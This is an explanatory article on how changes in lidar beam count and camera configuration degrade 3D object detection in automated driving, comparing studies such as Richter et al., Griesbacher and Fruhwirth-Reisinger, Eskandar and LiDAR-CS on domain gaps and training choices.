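# How changes of lidar and camera setup affect driving perception, and whether confidence scores show it

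## How driving detectors depend on their sensors

3D object detection is the task of locating cars, cyclists, pedestrians and other objects in space from sensor data. In automated driving, a neural network called the detector takes camera images, lidar measurements or both and returns a box for each object it finds. Engineers train the network on recordings in which annotators have marked the correct boxes. Every recording comes from some sensor configuration, meaning the number, type, position and optical or scanning properties of the sensors on the vehicle. Ordinary training fits the network's weights to the patterns that this configuration produces and does not prepare the network for a different one.

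This dependence becomes a practical problem when a company switches to a lidar with fewer beams, fits a different camera lens or moves its software to a taller car. Running a trained detector on a new sensor configuration without adaptation is called direct transfer, and it can cause missed objects and misplaced boxes. The detector also gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Later stages of the driving software use that score to decide which boxes to act on, so it matters whether the scores fall when accuracy does.

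### How a spinning lidar produces a point cloud

A lidar fires a short laser pulse and computes the distance to an object from the delay of the reflection. For a car 30 m away, the delay is about 200 nanoseconds. A spinning lidar rotates a stack of lasers around an upright axis, with each laser fixed at a different vertical angle. Each beam traces one ring of measurements per turn, and the number of beams is called the beam count.

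Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, describe each measurement by three numbers: the range r, the azimuth θ (the horizontal direction) and the inclination φ (the angle above or below the horizontal). Ordinary coordinates follow from these:

x = r · cos φ · cos θ, y = r · cos φ · sin θ, z = r · sin φ

Together, the points form the point cloud. The same data also fit into a grid called the range image, which has one row per inclination and one column per azimuth. Removing every second beam deletes every second row.

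The number of points that fall on an object, its point density, depends on its distance and on the angles between neighbouring measurements. The lidar of nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, has 32 beams spread over 40° (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). Scale AI, the company that annotated the data, lists about 1,080 points per ring, or roughly 34,500 per turn. Neighbouring rings are therefore about 1.3° apart, and neighbouring points on a ring about 0.33°. At 30 m, the gaps are 68 cm and 17 cm, so two or three rings with ten points each fall on the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high.

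A 64-beam lidar puts many more points on the same car. The one used in *A\*3D Dataset* (2019) has a horizontal spacing of 0.17° and a vertical spacing of 0.33° to 0.5°, so it puts six to nine rings of about 20 points each on the car's rear. The horizontal and vertical gaps between points grow in proportion to distance, so the number of points on the car falls roughly with the square of the distance. At 60 m, the 32-beam sensor puts perhaps five points on the car.

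Point density can affect a detector's accuracy even when the sensor stays the same. Caesar and colleagues trained PointPillars, a lidar detector that sorts points into vertical columns, on single turns of the lidar and on ten turns merged into a denser set of points. Mean average precision, the usual accuracy score, rose from 21.9 to 28.8 out of 100 with the merged turns. Part of that gain may come from timing, since merged turns also show how objects move.

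### How a camera maps a point to a pixel

A camera records direction and colour but no distance. The pinhole model describes its geometry in two steps. The extrinsics, which are the camera's position and orientation on the vehicle, convert a point from vehicle coordinates to camera coordinates (X, Y, Z), where Z is the distance along the viewing direction. The intrinsics then turn these into a pixel position (u, v):

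u = f · X / Z + cx, v = f · Y / Z + cy

Here f is the focal length in pixels and (cx, cy) is the image centre. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) write both steps as one equation, d · q = K(R · Q + T), in *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*. Q is the 3D point, R and T are the rotation and shift of the extrinsics, K is the matrix of intrinsics, q is the pixel, and d is the depth.

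An object of height H at distance Z is f · H / Z pixels tall in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. *CoIn3D*, a study of detectors across camera setups, lists focal lengths of 1,250 pixels for most nuScenes cameras and 2,050 for Waymo Open Dataset cameras. At these focal lengths, a car 1.5 m high and 30 m away is about 63 pixels tall in nuScenes and 103 in Waymo.

The division by Z also explains why 3D detection from cameras is hard. Every point along a line of sight lands on the same pixel, so *Delving into the Devils of Bird's-eye-view Perception* (Li, Sima and colleagues, 2022) describes depth from one image as an ill-posed problem. A monocular 3D detector, which predicts 3D boxes from a single image, has to infer distance from cues such as the apparent size of a familiar object or the point in the image where it touches the road. Both cues depend on focal length,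 and the second also depends on the camera's height and tilt. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) detector combines several images into one top-down map or 3D frame and detects objects there. It needs the intrinsics and extrinsics of the whole camera rig, meaning all the cameras on the vehicle.

Camera intrinsics depend on how images are processed as well as on the lens, so engineers can change a detector's effective camera without changing the hardware. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nuScenes team cut the top 300 rows from every image. Such a crop moves the image centre by 300 pixels but doesn't change the focal length, whereas shrinking an image to half its width and height halves the focal length in pixels.

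Extrinsics also relate the sensors to each other. To place a lidar box in a camera image, the nuScenes software converts the box from lidar to vehicle coordinates, corrects for the vehicle's motion between the scan and the exposure, and converts the result to camera coordinates. An error in any of these steps displaces the box.

### What a detector returns and how researchers score it

For each object, a detector returns a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Seven numbers describe the box: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading.

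Evaluation starts by matching predicted boxes to true ones. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the volume two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU with a true box of the same class exceeds a chosen threshold.

The IoU threshold determines how large a position error can be before a detection counts as a miss. For example, a detector might return a box of the right size and heading for a car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, but place it 30 cm too far forward, 15 cm to the side and 10 cm too high. The predicted and true boxes share 9.7 cubic metres and together cover 14.6, so the IoU is 0.66. Under the threshold of 0.7 that the KITTI benchmark uses for cars, the prediction is a false alarm and the car counts as missed. Under a threshold of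 0.4, the same box is correct. If the box is displaced only along the car's length, the largest accepted error is 79 cm at 0.7 and 1.93 m at 0.4. A strict threshold therefore mixes small position errors with real misses. A loose one mostly counts misses, but it also accepts a box that is almost two metres too close.

Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. If a scene has ten cars and four of the five most confident boxes are correct, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off. For each recall level, the evaluator takes the highest precision at that level or above, then averages these values over all levels. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes or thresholds.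 Papers report AP and mAP on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

AP depends on the order of the confidence scores and hardly at all on their values. Halving every score, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged. A detector can therefore have a good AP but poorly calibrated scores, so calibration, the agreement between scores and the share of detections that are correct, needs a separate measure.

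The nuScenes benchmark replaces IoU with the distance between box centres on the ground. It computes AP for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and averages the results, which are not comparable with IoU-based results. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule partly because a small shift can reduce the IoU of a narrow object such as a pedestrian to zero. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives a further reason: sparse lidar data is often not enough to estimate an object's exact extent. The rule favours cameras. In the nuScenes tests, the camera detector MonoDIS reached an mAP of 30.4 and the lidar detector PointPillars 30.5, although MonoDIS had an average position error of 74 cm and PointPillars 52 cm.

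To express the loss after a sensor change, researchers need a reference. The usual one is the target-trained detector, the same detector trained on data from the new configuration, which some papers call the oracle. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger (2025), in *An Investigation of Beam Density on LiDAR Object Detection Performance*, use the domain gap:

domain gap = (AP of the target-trained detector − AP after transfer) / AP of the target-trained detector

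If the target-trained detector reaches an AP of 80 and the transferred one 60, the gap is 25%. Dividing by the target-trained detector's AP allows for some datasets being harder than others, but the gap doesn't show absolute performance, since 60 against 70 gives the same gap as 72 against 84. The gap also depends on the IoU threshold. For the lidar detector SECOND, Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger found an average gap of 47.6% at a threshold of 0.7 and 16.0% at 0.4.

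Studies of camera transfer mostly report NDS*, a shortened version of the nuScenes detection score. The full score combines mAP with five kinds of error. Wang and colleagues dropped the errors in velocity and in attributes such as "parked", because the labels for these differ between datasets. That leaves

NDS* = ( 3 × mAP + (1 − min(1, mATE)) + (1 − min(1, mASE)) + (1 − min(1, mAOE)) ) / 6

with mAP on the scale from 0 to 1. mATE is the mean position error in metres and mAOE the mean heading error in radians. mASE is the size error, computed as 1 minus the IoU after aligning position and heading. An mAP of 0.40 with errors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3 gives an NDS* of 0.50.

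The formula has two weaknesses for measuring transfer. A mean position error above 1 m lowers the score no more than an error of exactly 1 m. The error terms also cover only boxes matched to a true object within 2 m, so a detector that misses most objects still gains points for the few it finds. With an mAP of 0.10 and errors of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, NDS* is still 0.30. NDS* is therefore safer to read alongside mAP.

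*Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2024) defines a "closed gap" to measure how much of the loss a method recovers. It is the method's improvement in score over direct transfer, divided by the difference in score between the target-trained detector and direct transfer. At 100%, the method scores as well as the target-trained detector.

### Why sensor configurations change

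Sensor setups change because dense lidars are expensive and cheaper models have fewer beams, and also because of better components and new vehicle models. The robotaxi company Waymo has documented a change that involved all of these factors. Waymo (2020) described its fifth-generation system, on the Jaguar I-PACE, as having one lidar with a 360° view and four short-range lidars around the vehicle. For the sixth generation, Waymo (2024) announced 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The news site Electrek reports that the fifth generation had 29 cameras.

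Waymo (2026) attributes the reduction to a new 17-megapixel image sensor, which covers the surroundings with fewer cameras than 5- or 8-megapixel sensors would, and says it also aimed to lower costs. The company also redesigned its lidar. It now adapts the sensor arrangement to each vehicle model, including the Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5. In July, Waymo (2026) reported that IONIQ 5 cars were already driving autonomously with a specialist on board. One fleet operator can therefore have several different camera setups on the road at once.

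According to Waymo, the new system also learns from data that earlier hardware generations collected, which reduces the driving needed to train and validate it. The announcements describe the change in sensors but give no detection results for old software on new sensors, so they don't show how much the change reduces accuracy.

Sensor setups on research vehicles also change. The car described in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) carries four lidar models from three manufacturers, and its operators improved the roof lidar in December 2025. A setup can also change without anyone modifying it. Fong and colleagues note that sensor alignment can deteriorate over time, which is why the nuScenes team checked it for every recording.

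### The datasets behind most measurements

Fleet operators seldom publish such data, so most researchers train a detector on one public dataset and test it on another. Four datasets matter most for lidar. The figures come from Eskandar's *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* and from *Zenseact Open Dataset* by Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023), except for the mounting height, which comes from Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger.

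| Dataset | Recorded in | Main lidar | Vertical field of view | Average points per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 64 beams | −23.6° to 3.2° | 120,000 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 32 beams | −30° to 10° | 34,000 |
| Waymo Open | six US cities | 64 beams | −17.6° to 2.4° | 177,000 |
| Zenseact Open Dataset | 14 European countries | 128 beams, 2.01 m above the ground | −25° to 15° | 254,000 |

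The point totals for Waymo Open and Zenseact include smaller additional lidars. Lidar heights vary more widely outside these datasets. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger also used two private German datasets, one with the main lidar at 1.78 m and one with the lidar on a truck at 3.41 m.

Camera studies rely mainly on nuScenes, Waymo Open and a dataset that the ride-hailing company Lyft recorded in Palo Alto with two fleets. Woven by Toyota now hosts the Lyft data. According to its *Perception Dataset* page, the data follow the nuScenes file format, which makes it easy to run one detector on both datasets. The values below come from *CoIn3D*, except those for Zenseact, which come from Alibeigi and colleagues.

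| Dataset | Cameras | Focal length (pixels) | Image size (pixels) | Front camera position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 6 | 1,250; rear 800 | 1600 × 900 | 1.5 m high |
| Lyft, fleet 1 | 6 | 880 | 1224 × 1024 | 1.7 m high |
| Lyft, fleet 2 | 6 | 1,100 | 1920 × 1080 | 1.65 m high |
| Waymo Open | 5 | 2,050 | 1920 × 1280; sides 1920 × 886 | 2.1 m high |
| Zenseact Open Dataset | 1 | fisheye lens, 120° view | 3848 × 2168 | top of the windshield |

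KITTI's four cameras cover about 90° ahead of the car. Sources differ on some details. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection via Perspective Debiasing* (2023) gives nearly the same focal lengths for nuScenes and Lyft, but lists the second Lyft image size as 1600 × 900.

### Why comparing two datasets does not isolate the sensor

Waymo Open and KITTI were recorded with different lidars. They also come from different continents, with different roads, weather and cars, and their annotators followed different rules for drawing boxes. When a detector works on Waymo Open but fails on KITTI, the drop in performance reflects all of these differences.

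Differences in car size alone can account for a large part of the drop in accuracy between datasets. Eskandar trained SECOND on Waymo Open and tested it on KITTI, where AP for cars was 16.4. SECOND starts from template boxes of a fixed size, called anchors, and adjusts them to the data. Changing only the anchor size at test time, without retraining, raised AP to 66.8. Both lidars have 64 beams, and most of the original failure came from the difference in car size rather than the sensor. Eskandar used labelled KITTI data to help choose the new size, so 66.8 is optimistic, but this conclusion still holds. The same adjustment raised AP only from 18.7 to 21.3 when the detector was tested on nuScenes, where cars are similar in average size to those in Waymo Open but the lidar has half as many beams.

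Location matters even when the sensors stay the same. Sun and colleagues recorded data in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View with one sensor design and still found a pronounced domain gap between the cities.

Labelling rules are harder to spot, partly because they depend on the sensors. The nuScenes team discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points, so a denser lidar on the same streets would have left more distant objects in the test. The rule also keeps objects that the lidar reached but no camera could see, and Fong and colleagues acknowledge that this unfairly penalises camera-only detectors. According to Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger, Zenseact has the opposite bias because its annotators worked from camera images, so objects hidden from the camera but visible to the lidar have no label.

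Studies also define object classes differently. To match the single "vehicle" class of Waymo Open, Wang and colleagues merged the cars, trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles in nuScenes, while *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* uses only the nuScenes cars. Both studies report NDS* for this pair of datasets, but their scores cover different objects.

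Some experiments avoid these problems by holding the scenes fixed. Eskandar removed beams from KITTI scans to imitate lidars with 32 and 16 beams. *CoIn3D* reconstructs nuScenes scenes in 3D and renders them as Waymo's cameras would have captured them. These methods are less realistic, because a thinned scan differs from the output of a real lidar with fewer beams, and rendered images contain flaws.

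Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger raise a different objection, that in practice a new sensor rarely comes without other changes. A detector might cope with fewer beams on familiar streets but not where the cars and roads are also unfamiliar. They therefore train on one dataset and test on another, varying the beam count first in only the training data and then in only the test data. The other differences between the datasets stay constant, so any change in AP comes from the beams. This method and simply removing beams within one dataset can lead to opposite advice on which lidar to train with.

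## What happens when the lidar has fewer or more beams

When a vehicle changes to a lidar with half as many beams, each object receives roughly half as many points. Detection gets worse because the scan contains less information, which would hurt any detector, and because the remaining points form patterns that differ from those in the training data. Retraining on the new lidar adapts the network to the new patterns but can't restore the missing information. Studies differ on how large each effect is, and on whether a detector for a sparse lidar should be trained on sparse or dense scans.

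### How many points land on an object

If neighbouring beams differ by an angle Δφ in radians, their rings are about r · Δφ metres apart at range r. An object of height h that faces the sensor therefore catches h / (r · Δφ) rings. With a horizontal spacing of Δθ, each ring leaves w / (r · Δθ) points across a width w. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of points:

N ≈ (h · w) / (r² · Δφ · Δθ)

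Halving the number of lidar beams over the same vertical field of view roughly halves the number of points on a car. For example, a lidar with 64 beams spaced evenly over 27° has a beam every 0.43°, which is every 30 cm at a distance of 40 m. Five beams therefore hit the rear of a car that is 1.5 m high and 1.8 m wide. With a horizontal spacing of 0.18°, each beam puts a point every 12.6 cm, or about 14 points across the car, for a total of about 72. With 32 beams over the same 27°, the total falls to about 36, and with 16 beams to about 18.

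| Beams over 27° | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m | 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 290 | 72 | 32 | 18 |
| 32 | 140 | 36 | 16 | 9 |
| 16 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 4 |

Removing three quarters of the beams reduces the number of points on a car as much as doubling the distance does, but the points are arranged differently. At 40 m, the 64-beam lidar spreads 72 points over five rings. At 20 m, the 16-beam lidar puts the same number on two or three rings, with nearly 30 points each. At 40 m, the 16-beam lidar often hits the car with a single ring, which shows the car's width but not its height.

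The formula assumes that nothing blocks the view and that every pulse returns. It also assumes evenly spaced beams, which many lidars don't have. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the beam angles of four roadside lidars. The 80-beam and 128-beam models both had 77 beams below the horizon, at almost identical angles. Nearly all of the 128-beam model's extra beams pointed upwards, so the two lidars put about the same number of points on a car.

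Cui and colleagues count only the beams that fall within the vertical angle an object covers, and call this number the effective beam count. Their 80-beam lidar, which concentrates its beams near the horizon, had an effective beam count of 21 for a car at 40 m. If the same 80 beams had been evenly spaced over the same field of view, the count would have been only 7.

The vertical spacing between beams also depends on the field of view. The 32 beams of the nuScenes lidar are 1.3° apart over a 40° field of view, but would be less than 0.9° apart over 27°. Horizontal spacing also varies between lidars with the same number of beams. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger list 0.11° for the 128-beam lidar in the Zenseact dataset and 0.18° for the 128-beam lidar on their truck, so the Zenseact lidar records about 1.6 times as many points per ring.

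### What missing rows do inside a detector

A voxel detector, such as SECOND, divides space into small boxes called voxels and computes features only for those that contain points. With fewer beams, whole layers of voxels become empty. On an upright surface 10 m away, the rings of points from the 64-beam lidar in the example are 7.5 cm apart, so every layer of voxels 10 cm high contains points. With 32 beams the rings are 15 cm apart, and about one layer in three is empty. The network learned its filters on stacks of voxels without these gaps.

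Eskandar tested this explanation by training three detectors on 64-beam scans with voxel heights from 6.25 to 12.5 cm. A taller voxel is more likely to contain points from a ring even when the rings are far apart. On scans thinned to 16 beams, taller voxels raised mAP by 3 to 7 points, while mAP on the original scans changed by only 2 to 3 points.

Small voxels still help when the sensor stays the same. *RESOLVE* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-, 64- and 128-beam lidars at an intersection, training and testing a separate detector on each. Cutting the voxel width from 30 to 10 cm raised SECOND's mAP by 17% to 20%, depending on the lidar. Choosing small voxels to improve accuracy on one sensor may therefore make the detector more sensitive to a later change of sensor.

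A pillar detector such as PointPillars groups lidar points into vertical columns, or pillars. Removing beams seldom empties a pillar at short range, because two rings of points on a car door fall into the same pillars as five would. It does change the number of points in each pillar and their spread in height, and the network computes its features from both. The later layers work on a flat map without separate height levels, which saves computation but loses detail about an object's shape.

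Pillars can also limit the benefit of extra beams, because many implementations cap the number of points per pillar. *GeoPillars* (2026) examined a setup where a cap of eight discarded 46.6% of the points within range, although the lidar had only 32 beams. The cap was used to degrade the input deliberately, so the figure doesn't describe a typical deployed system, but it shows how a denser lidar can produce many points that never reach the network.

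Point-based detectors such as PointRCNN and IA-SSD compute features from each point and its neighbours instead of using a grid. Working directly with the coordinates helps them place boxes precisely, but removing beams changes each point's neighbourhood. On the car at 40 m, adjacent rings are 30 cm apart with 64 beams and about 1.2 m apart with 16. At the wider spacing, a feature computed from all points within half a metre would describe a single horizontal line instead of a patch of the car's surface.

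Hybrid detectors such as PV-RCNN and its successor PV-RCNN++ find candidate boxes with voxels, then refine them with features from individual points.

### Two lidars on the same roof

Recording the same traffic with both sensors is the cleanest way to measure the effect of a lidar change. Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022) did this at the car supplier Bosch for *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*. They mounted 64-beam Hesai Pandar64P and 32-beam Velodyne VLP-32C lidars in alternating positions on one car, so location, weather and labels were the same for both sensors. They drove 7,800 km through six European countries and used about 13,100 frames with 432,000 labelled boxes.

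Richter and colleagues trained one network on each lidar and tested both networks on each. The networks had the same design, based on the detector PIXOR, and started from identical random weights. The paper gives only relative differences in AP. Setting the weakest pairing to 100 puts them on a common scale:

| Trained on | Tested on | Relative AP | Average points per object for a recall of 0.5 |
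|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 64 beams | 125 | 62 |
| 64 beams | 32 beams | 100 | 98 |
| 32 beams | 64 beams | 118 | 72 |
| 32 beams | 32 beams | 106 | 70 |

Richter and colleagues split these differences into an inference gap and a training gap. The inference gap is the change in AP when the same trained network runs on data from a different lidar. Both networks had higher AP on the 64-beam data, by 25% for the network trained on 64 beams and 11% for the one trained on 32. The denser lidar therefore improved detection even for the network trained only on 32-beam data.

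The training gap is the difference in AP between two networks tested on the same data, one trained on 64-beam scans and the other on 32-beam scans. The network trained on 64 beams had a 7% higher AP on 64-beam data, and the one trained on 32 beams had a 6% higher AP on 32-beam data. Matching the training sensor to the test sensor was better in both cases, and training on denser scans did not help with the sparse lidar.

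Because the lidars alternated on the roof, the 64-beam sensors recorded many more points than the 32-beam ones in some directions. The inference gap was largest in those directions. The training gap was about the same in every direction, which suggests that it doesn't depend on how many points fall on an object.

The point counts in the last column support this reading. On the 32-beam data, the network trained on 64 beams needed an average of 98 points per object to find half of the objects, while the network trained on 32 beams needed 70. Both networks received the same scans, so the difference comes from what they had learned. A detector must recognise how an object's points are arranged, so the number of points alone doesn't determine whether it finds the object.

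If a company moves from 64 to 32 beams without retraining its detector, relative AP falls from 125 to 100, a loss of 20%. Retraining would raise it to 106, but about three quarters of the loss would remain because the new lidar records less. The study covers only one network design and one pair of lidars, and it gives no absolute AP, so we can't tell how accurate any of these detectors were.

### Thinned scans and unfamiliar streets

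Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger tested whether the same pattern holds across datasets. They used Zenseact and their two private German datasets: Truck, with a 128-beam main lidar, and Rooftop, with a 32-beam one. To make the data comparable, they moved the origin of every scan to the ground, limited the view to 120° and 123 m ahead, and mainly compared results for a class covering both cars and vans.

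The first experiment compared datasets directly, using PV-RCNN++. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, the average domain gap was 67.4% for detectors trained on the sparse dataset and tested on a dense one, and 36.4% in the other direction. At 0.4, the gaps were 23.0% and 11.1%. This seems to favour dense training data, but Rooftop was the only sparse dataset. It also has larger cars on average and lacks labels for some distant ones, so the beam count may explain only part of the difference.

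Removing beams from the Zenseact scans produced 64-beam and 32-beam versions. The table shows AP on each version at IoU thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4, in that order.

| Trained on | Tested on Zenseact, 32 beams | 64 beams | 128 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenseact, 32 beams | 55.7 / 70.3 | 62.3 / 77.8 | 65.3 / 82.3 |
| Zenseact, 64 beams | 53.3 / 68.4 | 63.5 / 78.3 | 67.4 / 82.9 |
| Zenseact, 128 beams | 50.4 / 68.2 | 62.9 / 79.0 | 68.7 / 84.3 |
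| Truck, 128 beams | 39.7 / 58.4 | 51.4 / 71.6 | 57.6 / 77.4 |
| Rooftop, 32 beams | 25.1 / 60.5 | 26.7 / 69.0 | 22.4 / 73.0 |

In the first three rows, only the beam count differs between training and testing. The choice of training data changes AP by at most 5.3 points on any version of the test data, but the number of beams at test time matters much more. The detector trained on 32 beams gained 12 points at the loose threshold when tested on 128-beam scans, which agrees with the inference gap that Richter and colleagues found.

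In the last two rows, the roads, cars and labelling rules also change. AP is lower everywhere, and much lower at the strict threshold of 0.7 for the detector trained on Rooftop. Extra beams helped that detector find cars but not place them accurately. When the number of beams rose from 64 to 128, its AP increased from 69.0 to 73.0 at a threshold of 0.4 but fell from 26.7 to 22.4 at 0.7.

The thinned scans probably make a 32-beam lidar look better than it is. The horizontal spacing stays at 0.11° when beams are removed, whereas the real 32-beam lidar in Rooftop has a spacing of 0.2°. At equal vertical spacing, a thinned Zenseact scan would put almost twice as many points on a car as the real sensor.

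### Whether to train on dense scans for a sparse lidar

Richter and colleagues advise training on the same lidar that the vehicle will use, even if a denser one is available. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger conclude instead that denser training data are better whatever the density of the target. They base this on training with the three versions of Zenseact and testing on Rooftop. Comparing those results with the tests within Zenseact shows when each piece of advice holds.

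| Test data, 32 beams | IoU threshold | AP after training on Zenseact, 32 beams | AP after training on Zenseact, 128 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenseact | 0.7 | 55.7 | 50.4 |
| Zenseact | 0.4 | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| Rooftop | 0.7 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| Rooftop | 0.4 | 73.3 | 76.6 |

Training on scans with the same beam count as the test data works better than training on dense scans in three of the four cases. The exception is when the test data come from another dataset and the threshold is loose. In that case, dense training reduces the domain gap from 13.1% to 9.2%. The detector trained on dense scans found more of the unfamiliar cars, but it placed fewer of them accurately enough to pass the strict threshold.

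The IoU threshold therefore explains part of the disagreement. At 0.7, Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger's results agree with those of Richter and colleagues, who don't state which threshold they used. But matched training also gives better results at 0.4 when the scenes come from the same dataset, so unfamiliar data must be part of the explanation too. Perhaps a network learns more about the shape of cars from dense scans, and this helps only when the cars and roads differ from those in its training data, but neither study tests that idea.

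The advantage of dense training is also small, at 3.3 points of AP on a single sparse dataset. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger's paper gives an AP of 75.8 for the 128-beam pairing in one table and 76.6 in another, so differences of about a point probably mean little. The 3.3-point advantage is larger than that, but the same result on a second sparse dataset would make the case stronger.

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger put more weight on the loose threshold because missing a car is worse than misplacing it, and because other methods can correct many size and position errors. This is reasonable for judging whether the detector finds a car at all, but less convincing for braking or lane changes, where an error of almost two metres matters. A team with labelled data from its own sparse lidar has good reason to train on that data. If the team has only data from elsewhere, training on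 dense scans may help its detector find more cars, and the team can also thin those scans during training.

### How far the robustness claim holds

Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger also conclude that detectors are robust to a change of up to 64 beams at test time. This seems to hold for the detector trained on the truck data, whose domain gap on Zenseact at a threshold of 0.4 was 8.2% with 128 beams and 8.5% with 64.

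The truck-trained detector's AP fell from 77.4 to 71.6, and with 32 beams it was only 58.4. The domain gap, which is the difference in AP between this detector and the target-trained one, does not reflect most of this loss because the target-trained detector also gets worse with fewer beams. Its AP fell 14 points, from 84.3 with 128 beams to 70.3 with 32. The truck-trained detector lost 19 points over the same range, so the gap grew by only 5.

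Robustness in this sense means that retraining would gain little more after the change than before it. The vehicle may still detect fewer cars than it did with the old lidar, so the fall in AP is more relevant to someone deciding whether a cheaper sensor is safe.

Even measured by the domain gap, robustness lasts for only one halving of the beam count. At 32 beams, the gap of the truck-trained detector was 16.9%, twice as large as at 64. Results at the strict threshold are similar. Griesbacher and Fruhwirth-Reisinger write that doubling or halving the beam count adds no more than 3 percentage points to the gap. This is true for the first step away from the training lidar, which added 2.7 points for the truck-trained detector and 3.0 for the Rooftop-trained one, but the second step added more than 9 points for both. Such claims are better stated in halvings than in numbers of beams, because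 losing 64 beams out of 128 doubles the vertical spacing, whereas losing 64 out of 96 triples it.

In measurements from 2026, Cui and colleagues found that detection was worse with fewer beams, even when they trained the detector CenterPoint separately for each lidar. For a car 20 to 40 m away, the average position error was 11 cm with 128 beams, 29 cm with 32 and 77 cm with 16. Recall was 90%, 79% and 17%, respectively. The result for 16 beams also reflects a lack of training data, since that lidar yielded only 1,145 usable frames, compared with 3,770 for the 128-beam lidar.

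Cui and colleagues found that the effective beam count was linked to the accuracy of the boxes but had no statistically significant link to recall. In the Zenseact results, by contrast, AP fell by a similar amount at both thresholds and many cars were missed altogether. The difference probably comes from the test data. Cui and colleagues left out all frames with fewer than 40 points on the object, where a detector is most likely to miss it.

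Gains shrink as beams are added. Ding and colleagues trained ten detectors on data from each of their three roadside lidars. Average mAP rose by 7.4% from 16 to 64 beams but by only 1.0% from 64 to 128. They suggest that 64 beams already capture most of the useful shape information and that coarse voxels (30 cm wide in most of their detectors) keep the network from using the extra detail. On Zenseact, where cars can be more than 100 m away, going from 64 to 128 beams still raised the target-trained detector's AP from 78.3 to 84.3 at the loose threshold.

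### Changes that involve 16-beam lidars

Detection accuracy falls further as more beams are removed. Eskandar trained nine detectors on the full KITTI scans and tested them on the thinned ones. For cars, PV-RCNN reached an AP of 77.6 with 32 beams, close to the 81.5 it reached when trained on 32-beam scans. With 16 beams it reached 54.1, compared with 72.7 when trained on 16-beam scans, a domain gap of 26%. For pedestrians, the gap at 16 beams was 49%. The pedestrian results are noisier because KITTI contains few pedestrians, and at 32 beams the detector trained on full scans scored slightly higher than the one trained on 32-beam scans.

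*LiDAR-CS Dataset* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) simulates different lidar models instead of removing beams. It places computer models of vehicles and people in real street scans and computes what each of six lidars would record from the same spot. The sensor height and the labels are the same for all six. The table shows the mAP of PV-RCNN over five classes for three Velodyne models.

| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | 32 beams | 16 beams |
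|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 72.0 | 39.9 | 27.5 |
| 32 beams | 45.0 | 53.5 | 43.6 |
| 16 beams | 17.7 | 46.2 | 46.3 |

Moving from 64 to 32 beams lowered the score by 32 points, and retraining would recover about 14 of them. The domain gap is 25%, far above the 5% or 6% that Eskandar, and Richter and colleagues, found for the same change. Part of the reason is that the simulated 32-beam lidar covers a taller field of view than the 64-beam one, so its average vertical spacing is about three times as wide instead of twice. The simulation may also exaggerate the mismatch, since Richter and colleagues found their much smaller gap using two real lidar models.

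Beam angles mattered more than beam count in the simulation as well. The detector trained on 64 beams scored 70.6 on a 40-beam lidar, nearly as high as on the 64-beam lidar. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the similar vertical angles of the two lidars.

The studies disagree on how a detector trained on 16-beam scans performs on 64-beam scans. In Eskandar's tests, all nine detectors scored higher on 64 beams than on 16, but in the simulation, PV-RCNN's score fell from 46.3 to 17.7. Fang and colleagues write that detectors trained on a low-resolution lidar perform comparably on a high-resolution one. Their results support this only for the 32-beam model, and even then PV-RCNN lost more than 8 points.

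Real 16-beam data support the more pessimistic result. When Ding and colleagues trained the detector Voxel Mamba on their 16-beam lidar, its accuracy dropped by 40% on a denser one. When trained on 128 beams, the detector lost only 4.6% on the 64-beam lidar but 40% on the 16-beam one. All three lidars recorded the same intersection during training and testing, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain these losses. However, the 16-beam lidar differs from the other two in more than beam count. It is a RoboSense model with a 30° field of view and was mounted lower, whereas the others are Ouster models with a 45° field of view.

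Thinned scans may give milder results than a different lidar model because removing rows from a KITTI scan leaves the other rows at the same angles. For a detector trained on thinned scans, the full scan has rows at all the angles used in training, plus some new ones. A different lidar model has beams at other angles throughout.

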